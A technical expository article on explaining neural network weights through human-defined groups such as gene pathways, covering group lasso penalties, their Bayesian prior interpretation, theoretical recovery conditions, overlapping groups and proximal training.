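# Explaining neural network weights through human-defined groups: penalties, masks and their reliability

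## Weights, groups and priors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained network may predict well, but a person who inspects it sees only a long list of numbers. One family of methods sorts the weights into groups that people already understand, such as all the weights attached to the genes of one biological pathway, and explains the network group by group. For example, the explanation might be that one pathway drives the prediction and another plays no part. The standard tool is the group lasso, a penalty that Yuan and Lin proposed for linear regression in 2006 and that machine-learning researchers later applied to neural networks.

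### Weights, layers and the training loss

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b (the biases), and passes every result through a fixed curve g:

h_next = g(W h + b)

Each entry of h is a unit, or neuron, and each weight is the strength of the connection between a unit in one layer and a unit in the next. The first h is the input, such as the activity levels of 10,000 genes, and the last is the prediction.

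The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's predictions lie from the correct answers. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step so that the loss falls. Most practitioners add a penalty R(w), which depends on the weights alone and not on the examples. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole objective as

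minimise (1/N) Σ L(correct answer, network output) + λ R(w)

where N is the number of training examples, L is the loss on one example, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In a linear regression, each coefficient belongs to one input, and a reader can interpret it. This is no longer true once there is a hidden layer between input and output. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many entries in the weight tables but not the function the network computes. With the most common curve g, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, doubling every weight and bias that feeds a unit and halving every weight that leaves it also changes no output. Knowing that weight 17 in layer 2 equals 0.8 therefore gives a reader very little information about the task, because many other sets of weights produce the same function.

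Networks also contain far more weights than they need. Scardapane and colleagues cite work by Denil and co-authors, who learned only a small share of a network's weights and predicted the rest from those, in most cases with a negligible drop in accuracy. The weights a trained network relies on depend partly on its random starting values. Scardapane and colleagues write that, under the ordinary penalties, the network's final design is "a matter of initialization".

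Grouping removes some of this arbitrariness. If a group consists of all the weights that leave one input, swapping hidden units reorders the group without changing its total size. Doubling and halving still changes that size, so a small total does not by itself prove a small influence. A group whose weights are all exactly zero stays at zero under either operation, which is one reason methods that produce exact zeros appeal to people who want explanations.

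### What counts as a group

A group is a set of inputs, units or weights that people have put together in advance because they share a meaning. The genes of one pathway, a chain of molecular reactions that does one job in the cell, are the textbook case, and Xu and Ghosh (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection and Estimation for Group Lasso*, call them a natural group. The sensors on one device form another: if a wristband reports acceleration along three axes and skin temperature, these four inputs make one group, and a network that ignores the whole group allows its user to leave the wristband off. In an image network, the builder may reserve a set of filters for one visual concept, say "wheel". (A filter is a small table of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect a pattern.)

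A gene belongs to its pathway, and a temperature sensor to its wristband, before anyone builds a network. The wheel filters, by contrast, start out as random numbers and become related to wheels only through training, if at all.

Algorithms can form groups too. A clustering program may put together genes whose activity rises and falls together, or hidden units that respond to the same images. These groups can fit the data more closely than groups taken from a textbook, but they have no names. Someone has to look at the members and decide what they have in common, and that interpretation needs its own evidence. Human-defined groups are named in advance, so the name may not match anything the network has to learn.

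Much of the neural network literature on group penalties uses neither sort of group. Scardapane and colleagues define a group as all the outgoing weights of one unit. If the unit is an input such as a patient's age, deleting its group means that the network no longer uses age. Deleting a hidden unit's group makes the network smaller and reduces the computation needed to run it, but explains nothing. The penalty formula is the same in both cases, and would also be the same for a list of randomly chosen genes.

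### Weight decay, the lasso and the group lasso

Write w_j for a single weight and w_g for the list of weights in group g. The Euclidean norm ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of that list, in other words its length as an arrow. The three penalties are then:

- weight decay: λ Σ_j w_j²
- the lasso: λ Σ_j |w_j|
- the group lasso: λ Σ_g ‖w_g‖

If every group has one member, the norm is just the absolute value and the group lasso reduces to the lasso, as Xu and Ghosh point out. The square root is essential. If one squared the norms before adding them up, the sum over groups would collapse into the sum of all squared weights, which is weight decay, and the grouping would vanish from the formula. (Many versions also multiply each term by the square root of the group's size, and groups that share members need a modified formula.)

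The penalties differ most in how they act on small weights. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and the weight never quite reaches zero. The lasso pulls every nonzero weight with the same force. The group lasso pulls a group's weight vector w_g straight towards the origin with constant strength λ. A constant pull can bring a weight, or a whole group, exactly to zero.

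The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that the data alone would put a group's weights at z. The penalised estimate is the w that minimises

½ ‖w − z‖² + λ ‖w‖

Among all arrows of a given length, the one closest to z points in the same direction as z. Only the length t is left to settle, and it has to minimise ½(t − ‖z‖)² + λt. The slope of that expression is zero at t = ‖z‖ − λ. If this number is negative, the best available length is zero. Therefore

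w = (1 − λ/‖z‖) z if ‖z‖ is larger than λ, and w = 0 otherwise.

*The Degrees of Freedom of the Group Lasso* (2012) calls this rule block soft thresholding. It is the exact solution for the simplest regression problem, in which each coefficient has its own measurement. For harder problems, *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) lists it as one of the steps that an optimisation algorithm can apply repeatedly, and credits the proof to Yuan and Lin.

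When λ = 1, the group (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, so the rule multiplies it by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and it becomes (2.4, 3.2). The group (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5, which is below 1, so it becomes (0, 0). The table adds two more groups and the results of the other penalties at the same λ. Weight decay divides every weight by 3, and the lasso moves each weight towards zero by 1, stopping at zero.

| Data alone | Weight decay | Lasso | Group lasso |
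|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 1.33) | (2, 3) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.13) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 0.4) | (1, 0.13) | (2, 0) | (2.01, 0.27) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.27, 0.27) | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) |

In the third row, the lasso removes the weak weight, but the group lasso keeps it because its strong partner puts the group's norm above the threshold. A gene with a nonzero weight in a group-penalised model may therefore have been kept because of other genes in its group. In the last row, neither weight is large enough to survive alone, but together they have norm 1.13, so both stay in. This makes the method attractive for biology, where a pathway may matter through many small effects, but it also means that which weights survive depends partly on how the groups are defined.

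The same contrast appears in a network, where the lasso and the group lasso remove different connections. Scardapane and colleagues illustrate this with a layer in which two units feed five, giving ten weights. The lasso removes four scattered weights, so both feeding units remain in use. The group lasso removes all five weights that leave one unit, so that unit can be removed too. The sparse group lasso, which combines the two penalties, removes the same five weights and two of the other unit's, for a total of seven. Scardapane and colleagues trained their networks with standard optimisers, which bring the weights of an unused group close to zero but not exactly to it, so they needed a final cut-off to set the small weights to zero.

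Statisticians call a solution sparse when most of its entries are zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) lists conceptual clarity and computational efficiency among the benefits of sparsity. A short list of active pathways is clearer than 10,000 decimals, but it may still be wrong, and the probabilistic interpretation of the penalty helps explain why.

### A penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior

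In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what one assumes before seeing the data. The posterior is the distribution after the data have come in. Bayes's rule makes the posterior proportional to the likelihood (the probability of the data given the weights) times the prior. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log posterior(w) = −log likelihood(w) − log prior(w) + constant

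The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy for classification, are negative log-likelihoods. Squared error is also one, up to a scale factor, if the noise is Gaussian with a known spread. A penalty added to such a loss therefore plays the role of −log prior. Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020) explain this for neural networks in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*, where training with a penalty r amounts to assuming a prior proportional to exp(−r). *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) applies the same conversion to many penalties, but cautions that some of the resulting priors do not integrate to one and so are not proper distributions.

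Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian bell curve around zero, and the lasso to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak there. For the group lasso the prior on one group is

prior(w_g) ∝ exp(−λ ‖w_g‖)

and the prior on the whole network is the product over groups. (If the loss is an average over N examples, as in the objective above, λ in the exponent becomes Nλ.)

The formula shows exactly what a person assumes by choosing the groups. With λ = 1, the points (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, so the group prior gives them the same density, e⁻⁵ times the density at zero, regardless of how the group's strength is divided among its members. The lasso prior instead depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 for (3, 4) and 5 for (5, 0). It therefore gives (5, 0) a density e², or about 7.4, times that of (3, 4), favouring a single strong weight over two moderate ones. The group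 prior also has the same form for every group of a given size, so it contains information about which weights enter and leave together but not about which pathway matters. If a fitted model keeps the pathway for cell division and drops the one for digestion, the data determined that choice, but the person who wrote the penalty determined that the model would select whole pathways.

Minimising the loss plus the penalty means finding the weights with the highest posterior density under the prior that the penalty implies. Training a network with hidden layers may not find these weights, because the loss has many local minima and training may settle in any of them. A peak can also be a poor summary of the distribution around it, and Wolinski and colleagues say that it approximates the posterior only very roughly.

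Under a group lasso prior, exact zeros appear only at the peak of the posterior. The prior is a continuous density, so it assigns zero probability to a group's weights all being exactly zero, and no amount of data can raise that probability. *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014) notes that, for the ordinary lasso, coefficients drawn from the posterior are all nonzero with probability one. Xu and Ghosh report that posterior means and medians give no exact zeros for groups either. Analysts who want to drop variables therefore have to add a separate rule. For instance, *Adaptive Shrinkage with a Nonparametric Bayesian Lasso* (2024) sets a coefficient to zero when more than half of its posterior probability lies within one standard deviation of zero.

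Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that the lasso posterior does not concentrate near the true coefficients, even in the simplest setting, with one noisy measurement per coefficient and every true coefficient equal to zero. With n coefficients, the posterior puts almost all its probability at a distance of at least the order of √n/λ from the truth. For n = 10,000 and the usual choice λ = √(2 log n), that ratio is about 23. A good estimator facing one real signal among 10,000 coefficients has an error of the order of √(log n), about 3. (Both figures leave out constant factors.) Castillo and colleagues explain that λ has to be large to push the irrelevant coefficients to zero but moderate to leave the relevant ones alone. The lasso estimate itself still performs well, which they attribute to the geometry of the posterior's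 peak rather than to the prior. The theorem is reason enough not to interpret a zero estimate as a statement about probability, though it concerns the plain lasso in regression and does not automatically carry over to group penalties in networks.

A different prior avoids the problem. Xu and Ghosh use a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each group some probability of being exactly zero and spreads the rest over nonzero values. The posterior can then also give a group a nonzero probability of being exactly zero, so an analyst can ask how probable it is that a pathway plays no part. In their simulations, this approach selected far fewer irrelevant groups than the group lasso did, but it takes more computation. Castillo and colleagues surveyed the algorithms of the time and found some that could handle hundreds or thousands of coefficients, far fewer than the lasso can handle or a modern network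 contains. The group lasso therefore remains the convenient choice, but when it sets a pathway to zero, this means only that the pathway's weights are zero at the best-fitting point for the chosen λ.

### Three ways to tie weights to groups

A penalty leaves every connection available but adds a cost for each group in use, so strong enough evidence in the data can outweigh the assumption behind it. A mask is a fixed table of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights, removing every connection that the human grouping does not allow. In some masked networks, for example, each hidden unit stands for a pathway and receives input only from the genes on that pathway's list. A training signal leaves the connections unchanged and influences what the network learns, for example through an extra loss term that rewards a chosen set of filters for responding only to wheels.

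Viewed as a prior, a mask is the extreme case because it gives the forbidden weights no probability of being anything but zero. The data can outweigh a penalty but cannot change a masked weight. With a training signal, the filters may learn the concept, or they may learn whatever background happens to accompany it in the training pictures.

All three approaches produce a group score, a number for how much the trained network relies on each group, whether or not the groups fit the problem. A group lasso fitted to pure noise will return a list of complete pathways if λ is small enough, because it keeps or drops whole groups and the groups have pathway names. A hidden unit labelled "cell division" keeps that label whatever it has learned to compute. Interpreting any group score therefore requires checking whether it reflects something the network learned from data or only the grouping that people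 built in.

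## Mathematical results on when a group penalty finds the right groups

The theory of group penalties is most complete for linear regression, where each input has a single coefficient and mathematicians can set the true coefficients in advance for a theorem or a simulation. They can then ask how close the group lasso's estimates are to the true values, or whether it keeps exactly the groups that matter. The answers can differ, because an estimate can be close to the truth overall and still give small weights to several irrelevant groups.

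### Strong group sparsity

*The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (Huang and Zhang, 2009) considers n observations of an outcome that depends on p inputs through a list of coefficients w, plus noise. People have sorted the inputs into m non-overlapping groups. A group is active if at least one of its true coefficients is nonzero. The list w is strongly group-sparse with parameters (g, k) if at most g groups are active and they contain at most k inputs in total.

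The number k includes group members whose true coefficients are zero. Suppose one pathway of 4 genes and another of 16 each contain two relevant genes, and no other gene matters. Then g = 2 and k = 20, although the number of nonzero true coefficients, written s below, is only 4.

Huang and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the squared distance between the group lasso estimate and the truth is at most a constant times

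(k + g ln(m/η)) / n

For the plain lasso they give the corresponding bound as a constant times

s ln(p/η) / n

The logarithms come from searching. The lasso must find each of the s nonzero coefficients among p candidates, so the logarithm multiplies s. The group lasso must find only g groups among m, which is a much smaller search if the groups are large. But once a group is in the model, its irrelevant members add noise to the estimate along with the relevant ones, which produces the term k.

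The gain therefore depends on k/s, the number of coefficients in the active groups per truly nonzero coefficient. The group lasso has the better bound if k/s is well below ln(p/η) and g is well below s, and the worse bound if k/s is far above ln(p/η). Huang and Zhang regard the latter as a fundamental drawback that no simple variation of the method removes. The penalty has to be strong enough to suppress the noise in a whole group, which introduces a bias that grows with k.

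An upper bound only limits the error, so a larger bound does not prove a larger error. The simulations in the same paper provide more direct evidence. All of them used 512 coefficients, and the main runs had 64 nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1 or −1. In the run with correct groups, these 64 exactly filled 16 of 128 groups of four, so k/s = 1. With 192 observations, the relative error (the distance between the estimated and true coefficient vectors, divided by the length of the true vector) was 0.04 for the group lasso and 0.34 for the lasso. Shuffling the coefficients among the 128 groups would scatter the nonzero ones over about 53 groups and raise k/s to about 3.3.

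In the run with wrong groups, Huang and Zhang used 32 groups of 16. The 64 nonzero coefficients lay in 16 of these groups, which had 256 members in total, so k was four times s. With 192 observations again, the lasso had an error of 0.36 and the group lasso 0.67. These figures come from a single random draw, but the lasso also had the lower average error over 100 draws at each of several sample sizes.

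The two formulas do not predict this result. For η = 0.05, and leaving out the constants and the division by n, the group lasso expression is about 359 and the lasso expression about 591, which would favour the group lasso. But the theorem also requires the data to determine the coefficients of any collection of groups slightly larger than k. This is impossible with 192 observations, because least squares could not determine the 256 coefficients in the 16 active groups even if those groups were known. Using groups that contain four times as many coefficients as are nonzero can therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable.

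A further run varied the group size from 1 to 64 and kept the number of nonzero coefficients fixed. Groups of 1, 2 and 4 fitted the signal exactly (k/s = 1), and in this range the group lasso did well. For groups of 8, 16 and 32 the ratio rose to 2, 4 and 8, and the recovery deteriorated. At a ratio of 8 the active groups cover all 512 coefficients, so the penalty has no irrelevant group left to remove. (Huang and Zhang list a ratio of 16 for groups of 64, but 512 coefficients do not allow a ratio above 8.)

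Small groups can also reduce the group lasso's advantage over the lasso. In another run, Huang and Zhang used 160 observations, held k at 64 and raised the number of active groups, g. The advantage shrank as g grew, and at g = 64, where every active group has one member, the two methods coincide. The group lasso gains most from a few large groups whose members are all active. Pathway databases rarely guarantee such groups, since a disease may involve only a handful of a pathway's listed genes.

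### Group size and the threshold

Groups of different sizes contain different amounts of noise. This is clearest in an orthonormal design, where the columns of input values are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The group lasso then handles each group separately through block soft thresholding, which compares the group's norm with a threshold.

If the noise in each coefficient has standard deviation 1, an irrelevant group of 100 coefficients has an estimated norm near √100 = 10. Suppose a relevant group of 4 has estimated coefficients of 2 each, giving it a norm of 4. A threshold of 5 for both groups would keep the irrelevant group and drop the relevant one. The usual remedy is to make the threshold proportional to the square root of the group's size. With a factor of 1.2, the thresholds become 12 and 2.4, which drop the irrelevant group and keep the relevant one.

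This correction is still imperfect. The norm of a pure-noise group fluctuates around its typical value by an amount that hardly depends on the group's size, so the fluctuation matters more for small groups, whose typical norm is small. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a pure-noise group exceeds its threshold.

| Threshold | Noise group of 100, norm 10 | Real group of 4, norm 4 | Noise passes, size 100 | Noise passes, size 4 |
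|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for every group | kept, norm 5 | dropped | almost always | under 0.01% |
| 1.2 × √size | dropped | kept, norm 1.6 | 0.3% | 22% |
| √size + 1.5 | dropped | kept, norm 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Under the square-root rule, an irrelevant pathway of 4 genes would enter the model about 80 times as often as one of 100. Adding a constant to the penalty makes these rates more equal, and Huang and Zhang's theorem uses a penalty of this form, a multiple of √size plus a constant. But the constant also shrinks the real group to only an eighth of its estimated norm.

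Huang and Zhang used the plain square-root rule in their simulations, and uneven group sizes still caused problems. They built 32 large groups and 32 single-member groups, and made four groups active. The group lasso beat the lasso when all four active groups were large and when two were large and two had a single member, but it did worse than the lasso when all four had a single member. They attribute this to the group lasso favouring large groups, and consider it unrealistic to tune a separate penalty for every group. It is therefore worth checking how the penalty treated size before comparing the scores of two pathways of very different sizes.

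### Groups that share members

A gene can belong to several pathways, and the ordinary penalty then has the unwelcome effect of removing genes from pathways it keeps. Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, point out that the penalty sets groups to zero rather than selecting them. Dropping one pathway removes all of its genes, including those it shares with other pathways, so a kept pathway retains only the genes that belong to no dropped pathway.

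Their alternative is the latent group lasso, which the same three researchers first published in 2009. It gives each group g its own list of coefficients v_g, which is zero outside the group, and adds these lists up to obtain w. The penalty is the cheapest way of doing so:

Ω(w) = minimum of Σ_g d_g ‖v_g‖, over all lists with Σ_g v_g = w

Here d_g is the weight the analyst assigns to group g. A gene can now have a nonzero coefficient if at least one of its groups is selected, so the selected genes tend to form a union of whole groups.

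Suppose three genes form the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, each with a group weight of 1. For the coefficients w = (1, 1, 0), the ordinary penalty is √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41, because gene 2 belongs to both groups. Removing gene 2 would lower it. The latent penalty assigns all of w to {1, 2} and equals √2 ≈ 1.41. To compute it, the analyst gives each group its own copy of gene 2's column and runs an ordinary group lasso on the enlarged data. *Group selection and shrinkage* (Thompson and Vahid, 2022) uses the same construction and notes that it allows either group to enter without the other.

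Copying columns makes it easy to add more groups, such as every available pathway list, but adding groups can weaken the guarantees on error. In *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso*, Percival (2011) shows that his error bounds for the latent penalty increase with the number of groups, the size of the largest group and the number of groups that share an input. The bound on prediction error grows like log p if the number of groups is of the same order as the number of inputs p and the groups stay small, but like p^(3/2) if every possible subset of inputs is a group. The theorem's condition on the data also becomes harder to satisfy as the overlap increases.

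Nested groups cause a different problem, which directly affects explanations. Percival considers the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, with equal weights, and true coefficients (a, a, 0, 0, c). Assigning the first two coefficients to {1, 2}, to {1, 2, 3, 4} or partly to each gives the same penalty and the same predictions, so the fit cannot determine which group they should be attributed to. If inputs 3 and 4 then receive even tiny nonzero estimates, using the large group gives a strictly smaller penalty than using the two small ones together.

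Square-root weights reverse the preference but do not solve the problem. If a large group consists exactly of two separate smaller ones, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the penalty for using the two small groups is never larger than the penalty for using the large one, whatever the coefficients are. When a catalogue lists both a broad process and its parts, the choice of weights can therefore determine whether the process or its parts appear in the explanation. Obozinski and colleagues also stress that, once groups overlap, the weights determine which sets of inputs the method can recover.

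Overlap did only mild harm in Percival's simulation. He used 512 coefficients, groups of eight consecutive inputs and 192 observations, and let neighbouring groups share between zero and seven members. The error rose modestly with the first few steps of overlap, then fell back to its starting level when neighbours shared four members, because about half of the groups were then redundant. In a second run, in which neighbours shared three members, the method needed fewer observations than the lasso to reach its lowest error. Every true signal in these runs was a union of groups on the list, so the simulation tests overlap but not wrong groups. Percival's large-sample analysis shows, however, that if no combination of groups matches the true pattern, the estimator can retain irrelevant inputs no matter how much data there is.

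### Correlation between relevant and irrelevant groups

A group penalty can select the wrong groups even when the groups are defined correctly. In *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, Bach (2007) studies when the group lasso selects exactly the active groups as the number of observations grows, for a fixed number of non-overlapping groups. This depends on how strongly the irrelevant groups correlate with the active ones.

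A group penalty can select irrelevant groups because it shrinks the coefficients of the active groups, which leaves part of their effect unexplained. An irrelevant group enters the model if it correlates with this unexplained part strongly enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it.

Let J be the set of active groups, Σ_JJ the table of covariances among their inputs, and Σ_iJ the covariances between an irrelevant group i and those inputs. Scale the true coefficients of each active group to length one and put them together in a list u_J. With equal weights for all groups, the condition is

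‖Σ_iJ Σ_JJ⁻¹ u_J‖ < 1 for every irrelevant group i

If this holds, and λ goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n, the probability of selecting exactly the right groups tends to one. If the left-hand side exceeds 1 for any irrelevant group, no choice of λ gives both the right groups and the right coefficients in the limit. (A λ that does not go to zero may still give the right groups in some such cases, but with the wrong coefficients.)

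A small example shows how demanding the condition is. Take two active groups of two inputs each, with all four inputs uncorrelated and of variance 1. Add an irrelevant group of two inputs, each of which has a correlation of 0.6 with its counterpart in each active group. The left-hand side is then 0.6 times the length of u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the scaled coefficients of the two active groups. If these point in the same direction, the result is 1.2 and the condition fails. If they are at right angles, it is 0.85 and the condition holds. The correlations are the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows them still needs the coefficients, which the method is supposed to find, to tell whether the selection is trustworthy.

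Bach drew 10,000 random problems with four groups of two inputs, two of them active, and fitted each using 1,000 observations. When the left-hand side of the condition was below 1, some value of λ almost always gave the right groups and accurate coefficients. The success rate fell as the left-hand side rose above 1. Expression levels of genes in related pathways often rise and fall together, so there is little reason to assume that the condition holds for them.

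The adaptive group lasso starts with an ordinary least-squares fit and penalises each group in inverse proportion to a power of its norm in that fit. Irrelevant groups have small norms in the fit and so receive large penalties, and Bach proves that the correlation condition is then no longer needed. He also notes that dropping every group whose least-squares norm is below a well-chosen cut-off gives the same guarantee. Both procedures require a unique least-squares solution, which does not exist when, for example, 10,000 genes are measured in 200 patients.

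### What to do about doubtful groups

When the groups may be too broad, a common choice is the sparse group lasso, which adds the lasso penalty to the group penalty:

λ₁ Σ_g ‖w_g‖ + λ₂ Σ_j |w_j|

In the orthonormal case the solution takes two steps. Each coefficient first moves towards zero by λ₂, stopping at zero, and then the group lasso rule with threshold λ₁ is applied to the result. For λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, the pair (3, 0.4) becomes (2.5, 0) and then (2, 0). The pair (0.8, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.3), whose norm of 0.42 is below the threshold, so both coefficients are set to zero. The plain group lasso with λ = 1 kept both members of each pair. The method can therefore remove irrelevant members from a relevant group, but it also loses some groups made up of many small effects. It helps less when the relevant genes are scattered over many groups, since an isolated relevant gene is shrunk by both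 penalties.

A single-member group has the penalty |w_j|, so adding the lasso term is the same as adding every input as a group of its own. Huling, Lundine and Leonard (2023), in *Doubly structured sparsity for grouped multivariate responses*, do this to predict 18 scores of children's ability to function after a neurological injury or illness. The scores belong to three domains: mobility, cognition and self-care. For each predictor, such as a billing code, the groups are its effects on all 18 scores, on the scores of each domain, and on each score alone. A code can therefore matter for cognition only, or for a single score. To check the domains against the data, Huling and colleagues clustered the scores by their correlations, and the clusters matched the three domains. This check is easy to run, but it shows only that the scores within a domain vary together, not that the same predictors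 affect them. It also doesn't solve Bach's problem that consistent selection without adaptive weights needs a correlation condition.

To reduce this shrinkage, Thompson and Vahid add a fixed penalty λ₀ for each group in use to the usual group penalty with strength λ₁. In the orthonormal case, the estimator first reduces a group's norm by λ₁, then keeps the group only if the remaining norm is at least √(2λ₀). For the group of norm 4 in the example on group size, setting λ₁ = 0 and λ₀ = 2.88 gives the same cut-off of 2.4 as the square-root rule, but leaves the norm at 4 instead of reducing it to 1.6. Thompson and Vahid keep some shrinkage because it makes the estimate more robust to noise. However, finding the exact optimum becomes a combinatorial problem. Their algorithm handles millions of inputs, but its solutions are approximate.

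Ghosh and Mukherjee (2025), in *Learning under Latent Group Sparsity via Diffusion on Networks*, dispense with a fixed list of groups. They start from a network in which related inputs are linked, and let the squared coefficients spread along the links as heat would. After a time t they take the square root of the amount at each input and add up the results:

Λ_t(w) = Σ_i √((e^(−tL) w²)_i)

L is the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which inputs are linked, and w² is the list of squared coefficients. At t = 0 nothing has spread, and the penalty is the lasso. If the network consists of separate clusters, the squared coefficients even out within each cluster as t grows, and the penalty approaches the group lasso with square-root weights. For two linked inputs with coefficients 3 and 4, the squares 9 and 16 even out to 12.5 each. The penalty rises from 3 + 4 = 7 to 2√12.5 ≈ 7.07, which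 is √2 times the group's norm of 5.

The analyst chooses t by cross-validation, which measures how well the model predicts data left out of the fit. If the network is uninformative, a small t reduces the method to the lasso. Ghosh and Mukherjee tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 inputs in four groups, two of them active. They built the network from the correlations between inputs and compared their method with a group lasso whose groups came from a clustering program.

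In an easy setting, where the clustering was 99% accurate, both methods found all the relevant inputs and predicted equally well, but the group lasso excluded only 33% of the irrelevant inputs, while the main version of the new method excluded all of them. In a hard setting, where the clustering was 50% accurate, the new method excluded about 92% of the irrelevant inputs but found only about 60% of the relevant ones. The group lasso excluded 34% of the irrelevant inputs and found 93% of the relevant ones. Part of the difference may come from the new method's last step, which sorts the coefficients into two clusters by size and sets the smaller ones to zero. On four real data sets, the new method had a lower error for spam detection (0.11 against 0.18) and nearly the same error for gene activity, climate and stock prices.

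None of these comparisons used groups defined by people. A user could supply a network of known gene interactions instead of correlations, and fitting t to the data could then reduce the network's influence. But at intermediate values of t the inputs no longer fall into separate groups, so the method no longer provides the list of named pathways that made the group lasso attractive as an explanation. The penalty is also non-convex, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one, and the theorems of Ghosh and Mukherjee cover only the best solution in a neighbourhood of the truth.

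### From linear models to neural networks

The selection and error theorems above compare an estimate with a true list of coefficients. In Bach's setting, this list is unique because the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible. A neural network has no unique list of true weights, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A selection theorem for networks therefore has to define the right groups through the function, for example as the inputs that the output depends on.

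A regression coefficient also has a fixed scale, so shrinking it changes the predictions. In a network, the rescaling between layers described earlier can make a group penalty on the inputs arbitrarily small without changing the output. Unless something also limits the later layers, the penalty may measure how the network's scale is distributed across layers.

The theorems for the ordinary group lasso describe the exact minimum of a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also global. Network training offers no such guarantee, so two runs can end at solutions that use different groups. The selected groups can also depend on a final cut-off like the one Scardapane and colleagues needed, and none of these results includes such a cut-off.

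Linear theory can also define relevance too narrowly for a network. Bach's theorem allows the true relationship to be nonlinear, but it then concerns the groups in the best linear predictor. If an outcome depends on the square of an input that is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best linear coefficient for that input is zero, so the input is irrelevant under the theorem. A network can learn the square. It can also learn an effect that appears only when two pathways are active together, and there is no unique way to divide that effect between them.

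Even the correlation condition does not carry over directly to groups of hidden units. In regression, the inputs fix the covariances between groups. But the activity of hidden units depends on the weights below them, so training changes the correlations between groups while the penalty is selecting among them.

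## Group penalties and group scores inside a neural network

A group penalty in a neural network usually acts on the first layer. Whether the size of a group's weights is informative then depends on the penalties on the other layers, the training algorithm and the correlations between inputs.

### Placing the penalty

The first weight table W has one row per hidden unit and one column per input, so Scardapane and colleagues' group for input j is column j. They multiply each group's norm by the square root of the number of weights in the group.

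To penalise a human-defined group G, such as a pathway, one pools the columns of its members into a single norm:

‖W_G‖ = √(Σ_{j in G} Σ_i W_ij²)

If a pathway has 20 genes and the first layer has 100 hidden units, the pathway's group has 2,000 weights and a size factor of √2000 ≈ 44.7. Penalising each gene separately would give 20 groups with a factor of 10 each. The two penalties are equal if all 20 genes' weight vectors have the same norm. If only one gene has nonzero weights, the pathway penalty is √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large as the separate penalty, so it discourages the network from using one gene of a pathway alone.

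When all the pooled columns are zero, the output cannot depend on any gene in the pathway, because the genes enter the network only through these columns. A nonzero column does not guarantee that its input affects the output, since it may lead only to hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. Exact zeros are therefore the most reliable information the weights provide, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

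### One training step

The norm ‖w‖ has a kink at zero, where it has no gradient. Proximal methods avoid this difficulty by handling the loss and the penalty one after the other. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, train their networks this way. With step size η, one step is as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, plus any smooth penalty such as weight decay, for every weight in the network.
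2. Move every weight by η times its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Apply block soft thresholding to each group in the first layer, with threshold ηλ. (Luo and Halabi write the threshold simply as λ.)

If η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.1. Suppose one pathway has weights (0.5, 0.7) and gradient (−1, −1). The second step moves the weights to (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, and the third step multiplies them by 0.9, giving (0.54, 0.72). Another pathway has weights (0.06, 0.03) and gradient (0.3, −0.1). The second step gives (0.03, 0.04), whose norm of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the third step sets both weights to exactly zero. They stay at zero until the norm of their loss gradient exceeds λ.

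Plain gradient descent can overshoot zero instead of stopping there. If the loss is flat at (0.03, 0.04), only the penalty moves the weights, by 0.1 toward the origin. The origin is only 0.05 away, so the step lands at (−0.03, −0.04). The next step returns the weights to (0.03, 0.04), and they keep alternating between these two points. Smaller steps shrink the oscillation but do not produce zeros, so Scardapane and colleagues needed a cut-off at the end.

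In practice, proximal steps alone don't reliably keep groups at zero either. Most networks learn from small random batches of examples, which make the gradient noisy, and this noise can push a group away from zero again. Huang and Lee (2021), in *Training Structured Neural Networks Through Manifold Identification and Variance Reduction*, point out that convergence doesn't guarantee the right zeros. For example, the sequence (1, 1/t, 1/t) converges to (1, 0, 0) as t grows, but none of its members contains a zero. Their algorithm uses a weighted average of all past gradients, in which the noise fades. They prove that, under certain conditions, after finitely many steps its proximal points have the same zeros as the limit, though the limit may still be a poor local solution with the wrong groups.

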